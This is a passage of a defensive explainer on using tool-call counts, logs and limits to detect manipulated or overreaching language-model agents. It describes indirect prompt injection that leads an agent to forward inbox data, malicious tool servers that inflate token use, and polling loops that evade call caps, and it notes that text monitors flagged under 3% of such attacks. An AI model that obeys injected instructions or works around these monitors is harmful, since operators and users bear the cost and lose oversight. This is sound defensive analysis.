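# Tool-call counts and tool-use logs as security signals for language-model agents

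## What a tool call is and what a log of calls can show

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that software runs in a loop with access to tools. A tool can be a web search, a company's order database, an e-mail account or a computer's command line. On its own the model only produces text. To look something up, change a file or send a message, it has to make a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with given arguments, such as an order number or an e-mail address. Other software carries out the request and can count and log the calls. Companies that run agents do this to control costs, trace faults and watch for attacks.

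People who read tool-call logs for security worry that someone may have manipulated the agent into acting for an attacker and against its user, or that the agent may do more than anyone asked, possibly with no attacker involved. The simplest check for both is to count the calls, and to stop the agent or alert someone when it makes many more than the job normally takes. Whether this check detects either problem depends on how the calls come about and on what the log records besides the count.

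### The agent loop

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the loop into five steps. An application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of its arguments. The model responds with a tool call. The application runs the tool's code. It then sends the output back with an identifier that links it to the call. The model gives its final answer or makes more calls, which the application handles the same way. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, for example, the model returns a call to a weather tool with Paris as the location, the application fetches the temperature, and the model puts it into a sentence.

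The model requests a tool call and the application executes it, so code outside the model can record, change or refuse the call before it runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers do this with "hooks", code that runs in the operator's application and outside the text that the model reads. If a hook rejects a call, the model receives the rejection in place of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A log that holds only the calls that ran will omit refused calls, which are evidence of what the agent attempted even though they changed nothing in the outside world.

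According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the company's Copilot coding agent, the model receives the whole conversation on every pass, including earlier calls and results. A malicious sentence in the first tool result can therefore still be in the model's input at the tenth call.

The number of tool calls in a session can differ from the number of "turns", Anthropic's word for passes through the loop. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and writes a closing message in the fourth, making five tool calls in four turns. A developer can cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped this session after three calls, before the edit. If another message from the user is already waiting when the cap ends a run, the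 turn count restarts for that message, while the total for a spending cap keeps adding up across the conversation. Subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task) count towards the spending cap, but the basic usage figure in the final result excludes them.

A statement like "the agent made twelve calls" therefore needs to specify whether it counts calls or turns, whether it includes helpers, and whether it covers one run or a whole session (all the calls an agent makes for one task or conversation). OpenAI's max_tool_calls setting uses its own unit.

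Normal counts also vary widely between tasks. According to Anthropic, a question about which files a folder contains might take two or three turns, while a request to restructure a program's login code can chain dozens of calls. A single fixed limit has to be high enough for the long tasks, so an agent can make many extra calls during a short task without reaching it.

The operator does not have to write the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, so a company can use another firm's ticket system, for example, without building the connection itself. The operator can log the request sent to an outside server and the result that came back, but only whoever runs the server can see what it did in between.

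### What to log, and where to keep it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance. Its most detailed advice on agent logs is in *Input threats*, part of a larger guide to AI security. For each action, OWASP recommends logging the agent's identity, the type of action, the resource it touched, the parameters, the outcome, the permit or deny decision with a brief reason, and identifiers that link the action to its session and to other agents. The log should also include timestamps, the tool's name, and whether a human approved the call or the agent acted alone. For chains of calls, OWASP adds each call's position in the sequence, the tools before and after it, a summary of the output, and a running total of the resources the session has used.

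In an invented log entry, agent support-3 called the order look-up with order number 5520 at 10:42:07. This was the second call of session 8841. The access policy permitted the call, no human approved it, and it returned one record.

Most of that entry is metadata (facts about the call other than its text): the tool's name, the time and the length of the result. The order number and the returned record are content, which is where the personal data is. OWASP accepts that operators may have to redact the content, summarise it or store only a hash (a short code computed from the original text). An investigator can later check whether a hashed e-mail address matches another address hashed the same way, but cannot compare a redacted address with anything.

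OWASP also wants the audit trail kept in tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot modify. An attacker who controls an agent with command-line access could have it delete incriminating entries, and an agent with no malicious instructions could overwrite a log file while cleaning up a disk. Anthropic's developer toolkit writes session transcripts to the local disk first and lets the developer mirror them to a separate system, which is a better place for a security record. The agent's own conversation history is not a substitute, because the software replaces older messages with a summary when the history grows too long, and details can be lost.

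A log is "tamper-evident" if a later change to it leaves a trace. In the scheme that OWASP describes, software computes a hash of the input, the output and the processing context (the model version and its settings), signs it, and obtains a time stamp from an independent authority, so that even the holder of the signing key cannot backdate an entry. The hash includes the context because a language model can give different outputs to the same input, so a signature over the output alone would prove little. The scheme does not cover calls that never passed through the logger. OWASP says that all monitoring depends on the logged data being complete, among other things, but signatures on existing entries cannot show whether others are missing.

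OWASP suggests also storing the agent's stated plan, where the model exposes one, so that reviewers can check whether the calls match it. It warns that this stated reasoning is more text from the model and may not reflect the computation behind the action. Investigators should reconstruct inputs, outputs and actions rather than try to infer hidden intent.

### Manipulation and excessive agency

Prompt injection is the best-known way to manipulate an agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as an e-mail, a web page or a support ticket, and the model follows them against its user's interest. OWASP also uses the term for direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the agent supplies the instructions.

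An attacker can also use a malicious or compromised tool server, which supplies text that the model reads both before any call, in the tool descriptions, and afterwards, in the results. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a security vendor, treats every new MCP server as one more surface that the model reads without a trust boundary. A deceptive user may inject nothing and instead lie, for instance by claiming to own someone else's account. The session can then consist entirely of calls that would be correct if the story were true, so the lie is hard to detect from any log.

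Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks published in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or victims did not recognise the attack, and public incident counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

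The second worry, an agent that does too much, corresponds roughly to what OWASP calls excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. An injection can be the trigger, and so can a badly written prompt or a weak model. OWASP traces the problem to one or more of three root causes:

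- Excessive functionality: an agent needs to read documents, and the extension its developer chose can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: an extension that only has to read data connects to the database under an account that can also update, insert and delete.
- Excessive autonomy: an extension deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

All three are properties of the system that exist before the agent makes any calls. An auditor can find them in the list of tools and permissions. The log shows only the times the agent used the excess, so a very dangerous set-up can produce months of clean logs.

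In OWASP's example, a personal assistant summarises incoming e-mail using a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious message tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP offers a remedy for each cause: a plugin that can only read mail, a login limited to reading, or a requirement that the user review every draft and press "send". It also mentions a weaker measure, a rate limit on sending mail, which could reduce the damage. The reduction depends on how many messages the theft takes, which OWASP does not estimate.

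For prevention, the general guidance likewise recommends cutting tools, functions and permissions to the minimum, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and enforcing authorisation in the downstream system rather than in the model. It lists logging and rate limits separately, as options that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused". A log lets someone notice undesirable actions, and a rate limit reduces how many occur before then.

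That wording is from the 2025 edition. Excessive Agency is "now number three" in the new edition, says Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, in the September announcement by OWASP (2026). Infosecurity Magazine gives its previous place as sixth. The ranking mostly measures professional opinion. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners carries three quarters of the weight, and a set of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases carries the rest. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security consultancy's comparison of the two editions, finds the same three root causes and much the same mitigations in both.

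### The signals in a log

The call count needs less data than any other signal. An operator can use it as a call limit, a fixed maximum after which the software refuses further calls or stops the run, or as an alert threshold, which flags the session for review but lets it continue. OWASP recommends caps on tool calls per agent and per session, tighter caps for agents that process untrusted content, and an alert and an audit entry whenever an agent hits a hard limit. Citadelo notes that limits on the number of requests are no longer enough even against attacks designed only to run up a bill, since a single request can trigger a lot of expensive computation. The 2026 list also calls for spending caps and limits on loops.

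Rate is the number of calls per unit of time. By OWASP's calculation, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week, if it is limited to one per minute, and someone may notice it in that time. A rate limit does not delay an attack that needs only one call.

The kind of tool can be a strong signal when the agent has a narrow job and each tool does one thing. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as a general command line, because they allow too many undesirable actions. Narrow tools also help with monitoring, though OWASP does not mention this, because a reviewer can learn something from the tool's name alone. If an agent does all its work through a command line, every call in the log has the same tool name, and a reviewer has to read the arguments to learn what the agent did.

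Order means which call follows which. OWASP wants monitoring to detect, among other patterns, a sensitive operation after the agent has retrieved external content, which is the sequence one would expect from an indirect injection. Much legitimate work follows the same sequence. For example, a support agent always reads a customer's message before it acts. Order therefore probably works best as a signal where the proper sequence is strict, such as when an agent must look up an order before issuing a refund.

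Arguments and results contain the facts that usually settle a case, such as whose record was involved, who the recipient was, and how much data was returned or sent. They are also the hardest signal to use, because they contain the personal data and take up the most storage, and because a person or a program has to judge whether they fit the task.

Refused and failed calls make up the last group. OWASP recommends real-time analysis to detect high denial rates, because an agent whose calls are repeatedly denied may be following someone else's instructions. Its permissions may also be misconfigured, and only the details of the calls can distinguish the two explanations. An agent with excessive permissions has few calls denied, so the denial rate is least informative where excessive agency is worst.

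Operators can turn any of these signals into a rule. They then need to know what share of attacked sessions the rule flags (its recall) and what share of harmless sessions it flags (its false-positive rate).

### One support agent, four sessions

A hypothetical customer-support agent answers an ordinary question with three calls, which read the ticket, look up the order and send a reply. Its operator has set an alert threshold of ten calls per session.

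| Session | Calls, in order | Count | Alert above ten calls? | What separates it from the normal session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | read ticket, look up order, reply | 3 | No | – |
| Customer export | read ticket, export customer list, reply | 3 | No | Kind of tool |
| Reply to a stranger | read ticket, look up order, reply | 3 | No | An argument: the recipient of the reply |
| Forty look-ups | read ticket, look up order (40 times), reply | 42 | Yes | Count |

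In the export session, the number of calls is normal, but the operator can spot the problem from the tool's name. This requires only a list of the tools the job uses, not the content of the calls. The more basic problem is that the support agent had an export tool it didn't need, which OWASP calls excessive functionality. If the operator had blocked that tool, the log would show one refused call and the customer list would not have been exported. If the agent had instead reached the list through a general database tool, the tool's name would not have stood out, and the operator would have had to rely on the text of the query or the unusual length of the result.

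The reply to a stranger is harder to detect. The tools, their order and their number match the normal session exactly, and the timing and message length may match too, so a log without content cannot distinguish the two sessions. They can be distinguished by comparing the customer's address in the result of the first call with the recipient in the arguments of the third. This comparison works with hashed addresses but not redacted ones. A rule that flags mismatches will raise some false alarms, because some customers write from one address and ask for an answer at another. A reply tool that takes its recipient from the ticket would do more than this rule, because it would leave the agent no way to write to a stranger. This design follows OpenAI's advice to developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, which OpenAI offers as a way to make tool use more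 reliable.

Thresholds are meant to catch cases like the forty look-ups, and here the alert fires at the eleventh call. If ten were a hard limit, the software would stop the agent after it had read the ticket and completed nine look-ups. Nine orders would already be exposed, and the customer would get no reply. The count also doesn't show what happened, so someone has to read the arguments and results. Forty failed look-ups of the same order number suggest a database fault or an agent stuck in a loop. Forty orders from a single wholesale account are probably a busy customer with a long question. Forty orders that belong to forty unrelated people are hard to explain by anything an ordinary customer would write in one ticket.

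## A documented limit: OpenAI's maximum number of tool calls

Developers reach OpenAI's models through the Responses API, which returns a "response" to each request, an object containing the model's text and a list of the tool calls it made. OpenAI's reference page for this request, *Create a model response*, describes an optional setting, max_tool_calls, that limits how many calls to built-in tools OpenAI will process within one response. The limit applies to all built-in tools combined, so six web searches and four file look-ups would use up a limit of ten. OpenAI ignores any calls the model attempts beyond the limit.

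In *Deep research*, a guide to models that browse for tens of minutes and then write a report, OpenAI calls the setting the primary tool for constraining cost and latency. OpenAI does not present it as a security control in either place. Still, it looks like the caps that OWASP recommends, and an operator could easily assume that it covers everything the agent does, when it covers much less.

### Calls outside the count

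Built-in tools are the ones OpenAI provides, such as web search, file search and a code interpreter that runs Python. OpenAI puts tools on MCP servers in a second category and "functions", which are the developer's own code, in a third. On a literal reading, the limit does not apply to the second or third category.

The hypothetical support agent does all its work through functions in the company's own software. If max_tool_calls were set to ten, its forty order look-ups would not count toward the limit. The operator would have to count them separately in the application.

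OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether the limit covers MCP tools. The reference mentions only built-in tools, but the OpenAI guide to deep research gives a call to an MCP server as an example of what the limit counts. *feat* (Baig, 2025), a code change that copies the feature for Llama Stack (open-source software that offers the same interface as OpenAI's), counts built-in and MCP calls towards one total. Operators should probably test the limit before relying on it to restrict calls to an outside server.

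The limit applies to a single response, which is often much shorter than a session. When the application returns a function's output, it sends a new request, which produces a new response with a new count. If the support agent can also search the web and a session takes six responses, a limit of ten allows up to sixty searches in that session.

A session total would be more useful for security, but the model's supplier may have trouble keeping one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, reports that Anthropic has no reliable way to group separate requests to its public interface into sessions. OpenAI lets developers link responses with a conversation identifier or the previous response's identifier, but doesn't require either. The operator, however, knows which requests belong to one job and can add up the calls.

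Calls also differ in how much they do, so ten calls can be ten short searches or several hundred actions. A single call to the code interpreter runs a whole program, and one to OpenAI's computer tool, which operates a virtual computer, can carry a batch of clicks and keystrokes. With OpenAI's "programmatic tool calling", the model writes JavaScript that calls other tools. OpenAI does not specify in its description of max_tool_calls how those calls count.

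### What an ignored call leaves behind

Once the model reaches the limit, it writes its answer from whatever it has found. The user gets a reply that looks ordinary but may contain less than usual. When a response ends early, OpenAI attaches a reason. The reference lists four possible reasons: the model reached the maximum number of output tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), it reached a maximum number of messages, a content filter intervened, or someone steered the response while it was running. The list has no reason for reaching the tool-call limit.

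The operator can still check afterwards whether the agent used all its allowed calls. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, the response object repeats the max_tool_calls value, so software can compare that value with the number of completed calls in the output. If both are ten, either the agent needed exactly ten calls or the limit prevented it from making more. An unfinished eleventh call would show that the limit stopped it. One developer found such a call with the status "searching", but OpenAI does not document that status as a sign that the limit was reached.

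OpenAI's usage figures are a poor substitute for this comparison. The web-search figure in the response counts only billable searches. It leaves out discounted searches and actions such as opening a page, so an agent could open many pages and barely change the figure.

max_tool_calls produces a security signal only if the operator's software compares the number of calls with the limit and stores the result with the session, the task and the list of calls. Suppose a support agent that normally searches twice reaches a limit of ten in thirty sessions on one afternoon. If the operator recorded those events, they can look for what the sessions had in common. If the operator only set the parameter, the limit will still cap the bill, but nobody will know that the agent started making more calls than usual.

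### Two reports that the limit did not hold

In November 2025, a developer posted *Max_tool_calls being ignored* on OpenAI's community forum. The developer had set the limit to 5 on o4-mini-deep-research and given the model only the web search tool, but the output often contained more than 100 completed web-search calls. The developer asked whether they were missing something, and the thread has no replies.

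This is one user's report, which includes the request settings but not a full log. Part of the gap might come from what counts as a call, because a web-search call in OpenAI's output can be a search, the opening of a page or a search for text within a page. If the limit counted only searches, five searches could appear alongside many page openings. But this would require about nineteen other actions for every search, which seems unlikely, and the documentation doesn't describe such an exception.

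Another developer later posted a more detailed case, *Max_tool_calls exceeded*, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18 web searches in one response despite a limit of 10. The stored output showed eight searches, then a "compaction" (the replacement of older history with a summary), then ten more searches and an eleventh that never finished. The developer guessed that the compaction reset the counter. In another response from the same chain, ten searches completed and the eleventh stopped, as the documentation suggests it should.

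The sequence fits the guess well, but it is a single observation, and OpenAI does not answer in the thread. If the guess is right, the real maximum is the limit multiplied by one more than the number of compactions. The limit would then be loosest in the longest runs, where an operator most wants it enforced. The guess probably does not explain the earlier report, because a limit of 5 would need about twenty compactions to allow 100 searches, and the request in that post did not turn compaction on.

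Both developers found the problem by counting the completed calls in the output. An operator who treats a limit as a security control also needs to count calls independently, because a log rule written on the assumption that the limit works won't check for calls beyond it.

### Limits in other frameworks

LangChain is a widely used open-source framework for building agents. It limits tool calls through "middleware", code that runs between the steps of the agent loop. According to LangChain's *Function toolCallLimitMiddleware*, a developer can limit the calls in a "run" or a "thread". A run covers the calls since the last human message. A thread covers the whole message history, and its count carries over from one run to the next. The thread limit comes close to a session limit, which OpenAI's setting lacks.

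A LangChain developer can also apply the limit to one named tool. A run has no limit unless the developer sets one. When the agent reaches a limit, the default behaviour is "continue". The middleware then blocks the excess calls with error messages, according to a copy of the source code's notes on Supermodel. The model receives these messages and can finish with the results it already has. The developer can instead choose an exception, which interrupts the program. The exception includes the current counts and the limits, so it can be logged with little change.

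LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* describes a separate limit on requests to the model. This limit is also off by default, and the run ends when the agent reaches it, unless the developer chooses to raise an error instead. The two limits count differently because a model can request several tools at once. Synaptic, a small framework in the programming language Rust, adds three to its tool count when one model response requests three tools. An example in its documentation sets limits of ten model calls and thirty tool calls, and the agent stops at whichever it reaches first.

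| Framework | What it counts | Span | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Calls to built-in tools | One response | Optional setting | Ignores further calls |
| LangChain, tool calls | Every tool call, or calls to one named tool | Run or thread | No run limit | Blocks the call with an error message, or raises an exception |
| LangChain, model calls | Requests to the model | Run or thread | No limit | Ends the run, or raises an error |
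| Synaptic | Every tool call | One agent run | The developer supplies a number | Stops the agent |

The same limit can therefore have different effects. With a limit of ten, all forty of the support agent's look-ups would go through under OpenAI's setting. LangChain would block every tool call after the tenth but let the model reply to the customer, if replying did not itself need a tool. Synaptic would stop the agent.

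### What to count, and whether to stop

A limit for each tool lets an operator allow many harmless calls but few dangerous ones. Dangerous calls seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. An overall limit counts that e-mail the same as a search. A separate limit of one or two calls on the sending tool would not interfere with most jobs.

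Some operators limit the number of calls in a given period. *Rate limiting*, from the documentation of a small software library called ai-tool-guard, has an example that allows 20 calls a minute in general and three a minute for a tool that deletes records. This is meant to break loops in which a tool's result makes the model call the same tool again. Three deletions a minute still add up to 4,320 a day, so an operator who wants to limit the total needs a second limit.

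A limit can also count only suspicious calls. The code editor Cursor had a limit of 25 tool calls, and in *O3*, a thread on the company's forum, a user argued that it should apply only to failed calls or to identical calls in a row. The user presumed that the limit existed to prevent endless loops of bad calls. The suggestion suits that purpose because it would not interrupt long, productive sessions. It would catch forty failed look-ups of the same order, but not forty successful look-ups of different strangers' orders, because those calls are neither failed nor identical.

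The operator then has to choose between a hard stop and an alert. A hard stop works without anyone watching, and it limits how many calls an attack can waste. But it can also do damage, especially when it interrupts a series of writes.

Suppose an agent, working correctly, is moving 30 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each record it makes three calls: it reads the record, writes a copy and deletes the original. A hard limit of 50 calls lets it finish 16 records. It then reads and copies the seventeenth, but the software refuses the deletion. One record is now in both databases, 13 are only in the old one, and a second run that starts from the beginning may create more duplicates.

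An alert at 50 calls would have let the job finish, but it would also have let a hijacked agent continue until someone checked. One compromise is to check the limit between records, so that the agent completes all three calls for a customer before the software stops it. Database transactions can also help, because they apply a group of changes completely or not at all, but they can't undo an e-mail that has already been sent.

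Stopping a read-only job is safer, though it can be expensive. A user in another OpenAI forum thread, *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, spent a million tokens on a research run and got no output because a separate limit on output tokens was too low. If the model is told to finish when it reaches a limit, as can happen with LangChain's default, it can at least return its partial results.

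### Setting a threshold from past sessions

One common way to choose the number is to take a percentile of the call counts in normal sessions. In an invented example, the support agent's operator counts the calls in each of 1,000 past sessions that reviewers found harmless.

| Calls in the session | Sessions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 620 | 620 |
| 4–5 | 250 | 870 |
| 6–8 | 100 | 970 |
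| 9–12 | 20 | 990 |
| 13–20 | 8 | 998 |
| 26 | 1 | 999 |
| 44 | 1 | 1,000 |

Of these thousand sessions, 99% made 12 or fewer calls, so the 99th percentile is 12. An alert above 12 calls would flag the other ten sessions, a false-positive rate of 1%. If the agent handles 5,000 sessions a day, reviewers can expect about 50 false alarms.

The operator could raise the threshold to the 99.9th percentile, which is 26 calls, and expect about five false alarms a day. But an agent on a three-call job could then make 23 extra calls without an alert, compared with nine under the lower threshold. The estimate of 26 is also unreliable because it depends on one or two unusual sessions, and another thousand sessions might easily give 21 or 40. An operator needs many more sessions to estimate a threshold that high.

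Choosing a percentile determines the false-positive rate but not recall. Recall depends on how many calls attackers add, and harmless sessions contain no information about that.

Now suppose the company also runs a coding agent whose normal task takes about 200 calls, and the operator pools 900 support sessions with 100 coding sessions. Ranked from shortest to longest, the 990th session is now a coding session, with perhaps 240 calls. At that threshold, a support session of 42 or even 200 calls doesn't set off the alert. If the operator keeps the threshold at 12, every coding session does.

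Setting a separate threshold for each agent or type of task, say 12 for support and 260 for coding, helps with short tasks much more than long ones. Ten extra calls raise a three-call session to 13, which triggers the alert, but they raise a 200-call session only to 210, which is well within the normal spread. And a general assistant may answer a quick question and rewrite a program in the same conversation, so its operator has no single normal count to compare against.

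Human supervision may not fill this gap. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Why thresholds age

A percentile depends on the sessions used to calculate it, and those change. The best public data come from the same Anthropic study, which measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. In this study, a "turn" is that whole stretch of work and can include many passes through the agent loop.

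The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, but the 99.9th rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Alert thresholds are set in that part of the distribution. An operator who looked only at the average session would have seen almost no change, but an alert at 25 minutes would have gone from flagging fewer than one turn in a thousand in September to more than one in a thousand by January.

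The study measures the length of turns in minutes, not the number of tool calls. Anthropic notes that more capable models may do the same work faster and that subagents do several things at once, both of which shorten turns. The number of calls could therefore have grown faster or more slowly than the time did.

The rise was smooth across model releases, so recalculating thresholds only when a new model arrives would not have kept up. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious work. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic also concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, sessions can get longer without any change to the model.

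The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's possible explanations include that its user base had doubled by mid-February and that people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A threshold set in early January would have become too loose.

Sometimes the supplier causes a rise in tool calls. In *Gpt-5 calls web_seach_preview tool 10x more than before after 5th of September*, a developer reported a tenfold rise in web searches with no change to the code. In the five cases the developer checked, 31 of 52 searches had no query. Another user described a similar problem. A call-count alert would have fired repeatedly with no attacker involved. When the developer limited the calls with max_tool_calls, the results became much worse.

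An operator can recalculate the percentile every week from the latest month of sessions. This keeps the false-positive rate near the operator's target, but it also treats the agent's recent behavior as normal. In the GPT-5 case, the empty searches would have entered the baseline within weeks, and the alerts would have stopped even though the fault remained. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the longest sessions before the new threshold takes effect.

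## Attacks that make an agent waste calls and tokens

Call limits should be most likely to work against attacks that aim only to waste an agent's resources. In these attacks, which researchers call resource amplification, the attacker makes the agent use far more calls, tokens or time than the task needs. The operator pays for the waste, and if the model runs on the operator's own hardware, other users' requests may slow down too.

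A session costs roughly the number of calls times the tokens per call times the price per token. An attacker can raise the number of calls, the tokens per call, or both, but a call limit restricts only the number of calls.

Four research teams measured such attacks in papers from 2026. They used simulators, benchmark tasks, and accounts and servers that they controlled, so their figures don't measure how often anyone uses these attacks in practice.

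### A few very long calls

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious MCP server that prolongs its exchange with the agent. The server eventually returns the same result as a benign one, so the user still gets a correct answer. The attacker controls only the server and does not change the model or the user's question.

The team ran six models on 261 questions from a collection called ToolBench and 203 from another called BFCL. Each question needed only one tool. With the malicious server, the models wrote an average of 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per question, depending on the model and the collection. Both extremes come from BFCL:

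| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, malicious server | Increase | Increase per call, assuming six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 110 times |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 times | 73 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 times | 66 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 times | 29 times |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 times | 16 times |
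| Qwen3 32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 times | 15 times |

Most answers stayed correct under attack. On ToolBench, Llama 3.3 70B completed 98.1% of tasks with the honest server. With the malicious server, the attack worked and the answer was correct in 96.2% of cases. The gap was widest for Llama-DeepSeek on BFCL, at 95.4% compared with 76.3%. Wrong answers may not account for all of that gap, because the lower figure also excludes sessions in which the attack failed to prolong the exchange.

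The last column of the table depends on an inference, because Zhou and colleagues give their attack's number of calls only as a symbol. They allowed a comparison attack "6 tool calls to match our budget", so their own attack probably also made six calls, compared with one in a normal session.

The cap on output is consistent with this number. The models could write at most 16,384 tokens in one generation (a single uninterrupted piece of output). Seed-32B's average is more than five generations could produce at the cap (81,920 tokens) and slightly less than six could (98,304), so at least some of its sessions must have needed six or more generations, one of which may have been the final answer. If there were six calls, Seed-32B wrote about 15,050 tokens per call, or 92% of the cap.

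On these assumptions, Mistral Large's 658-fold increase comes from making six times as many calls, with about 110 times as many tokens per call. A call limit would be unlikely to catch this. For example, the hypothetical support agent makes six calls in an ordinary session, and its alert fires only above 12. OpenAI's documented limit might not count the calls at all, because they go to an MCP server.

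Token totals separate normal sessions from attacked ones much better. Across both collections, the highest normal average was 1,298 tokens and the lowest attacked average was 57,255, so an alert threshold of 5,000 tokens would have fallen between them. The gap will be smaller for most real agents, whose harmless sessions vary far more than sessions that each answer a one-tool question. An agent that writes research reports may produce tens of thousands of tokens on a normal day.

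A long running time is another clue. On the researchers' own server, the energy used by Llama 3.3 70B's ToolBench run rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours while the average power draw only doubled, so most of the extra energy came from the server running much longer. Harmless work running alongside the attack slowed to about half its normal speed.

### Limiting the damage and detecting the attack

Text-based monitoring flagged under 3% of the attacks, whether by safety judges (models that review an agent's messages for signs of harm) or by the agent itself. This is not very surprising, since the agent uses the right tool, does the user's task and gives a correct answer, so there is no dangerous content for a judge to find.

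Zhou and colleagues also tested token caps and call limits. Both limited how much the attack could waste, but it usually still succeeded without exceeding them. At 16,384 tokens per generation, even a limit of three calls allows 49,152 tokens, 565 times what Mistral Large normally wrote for a BFCL question.

A cap on what one session can cost limits the damage from an attack. It reveals the attack only if the session reaches the cap and someone learns of it, so an attack that stays under the cap goes unnoticed.

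Suppose the support agent handles 5,000 sessions a day at a normal cost of one cent each, and its operator caps each session at ten cents. A malicious server that pushes every session to nine cents raises the daily bill from $50 to $450 without reaching the cap. The cap still limits the bill to $500 a day, but the operator will keep paying the extra until someone notices the total and finds the server responsible. An alert on the average cost per session would fire on the first day, and a breakdown of costs by tool server would show which server caused the increase.

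Operators need a cap that stops the worst sessions, because an alert alone wouldn't stop one that loops overnight. They also need an alert, set at a much lower threshold, for sessions that are merely unusual.

### Many short calls

In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) measured an attack that mainly adds calls. The victim is a software company that charges customers a subscription and pays for its agent's model use, so a malicious customer can raise the company's costs without paying more. The agent finishes the customer's task but keeps checking the status of a background job.

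In one task, the agent had to create a channel in a workplace chat system and post a message in it. It normally made five calls. Under attack, it made 200 calls in each of three repetitions and used all 200 of its allowed iterations each time. The channel and a message were there at the end, although the researchers didn't check the message's wording.

Other models and tasks gave very different counts. In this selection, an asterisk marks the cases that reached the cap for the benchmark:

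| Task | Qwen3.8-27B | Nemotron 3 Super | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat channel | 5 to 200* | 5 to 200* | 6 to 201* | 5 to 26 |
| Office work | 2 to 120* | 2 to 16 | 2 to 120* | 2 to 17 |
| IT service | 7.5 to 200* | 6 to 22 | 8 to 200* | 6 to 16 |
| Support review | 30 to 44* | 29 to 40* | 40 to 65.5* | 28 to 48.5* |

These are selected tasks with simulated company software, and some of the figures are the team's highest recorded counts rather than medians, so the results are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

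The hard caps missed several cases. Claude Sonnet 5 made five times its normal number of calls on the chat task and stopped well short of 200. An alert above 12 calls would have caught every attacked session in the first three rows. That threshold would be useless for the support review, where a normal session takes about 30 calls and the attack less than doubles that number. DeepSeek's normal count for that task, 40, equals Nemotron's count under attack.

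Yu and colleagues also varied the conditions of the chat task under a cap of 40 turns. When the background job finished late, the agent made a median of 37 calls and then stopped normally, so a log of cap hits would not include such a session. A harmless request for a payroll function that the agent didn't have also led to a median of 25 or 27 calls, depending on the condition, as the agent searched its other tools. An alert at 20 calls would flag both kinds of session, and a reviewer would have to look at the calls to tell them apart.

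The tool names would help with that. In the attacked runs that reached the 40-turn cap, 36 of the 40 calls went to the same status tool. A harmless run with the same tool called it once. A limit of five calls on that tool would have stopped the repetition early and left the agent's other tools available. An operator would need a looser limit for agents that wait for slow jobs, such as a coding agent that checks whether a long test run has finished.

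The attack barely changed the size of each call. In tests on two models and two tasks, the number of calls rose by a factor of 7 to 10, and total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.7. Much of that total was earlier conversation that the model processed again. If repeated text is counted only once, the estimated increase is a factor of 1.62, so the bill may depend heavily on the provider's discount for repeated text. The researchers did not measure the billed cost.

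A cap can also miss extra work when it counts the wrong unit. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the agent could interact with its environment at most 60 times, but each interaction could include many requests to the apps. Under attack, Claude Sonnet 5 reached the cap and made a median of 2,722.5 requests, up from 29, or about 45 per interaction.

### The same number of calls at a higher price

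A malicious tool can raise an agent's bill without changing the number of calls by returning much more text than the agent needs. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines how a tool's reply stays in the conversation that the model rereads on every pass, with the provider charging for it each time.

If each model call starts with a prompt of P tokens and each tool reply adds T tokens, the total input over N model calls is:

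N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

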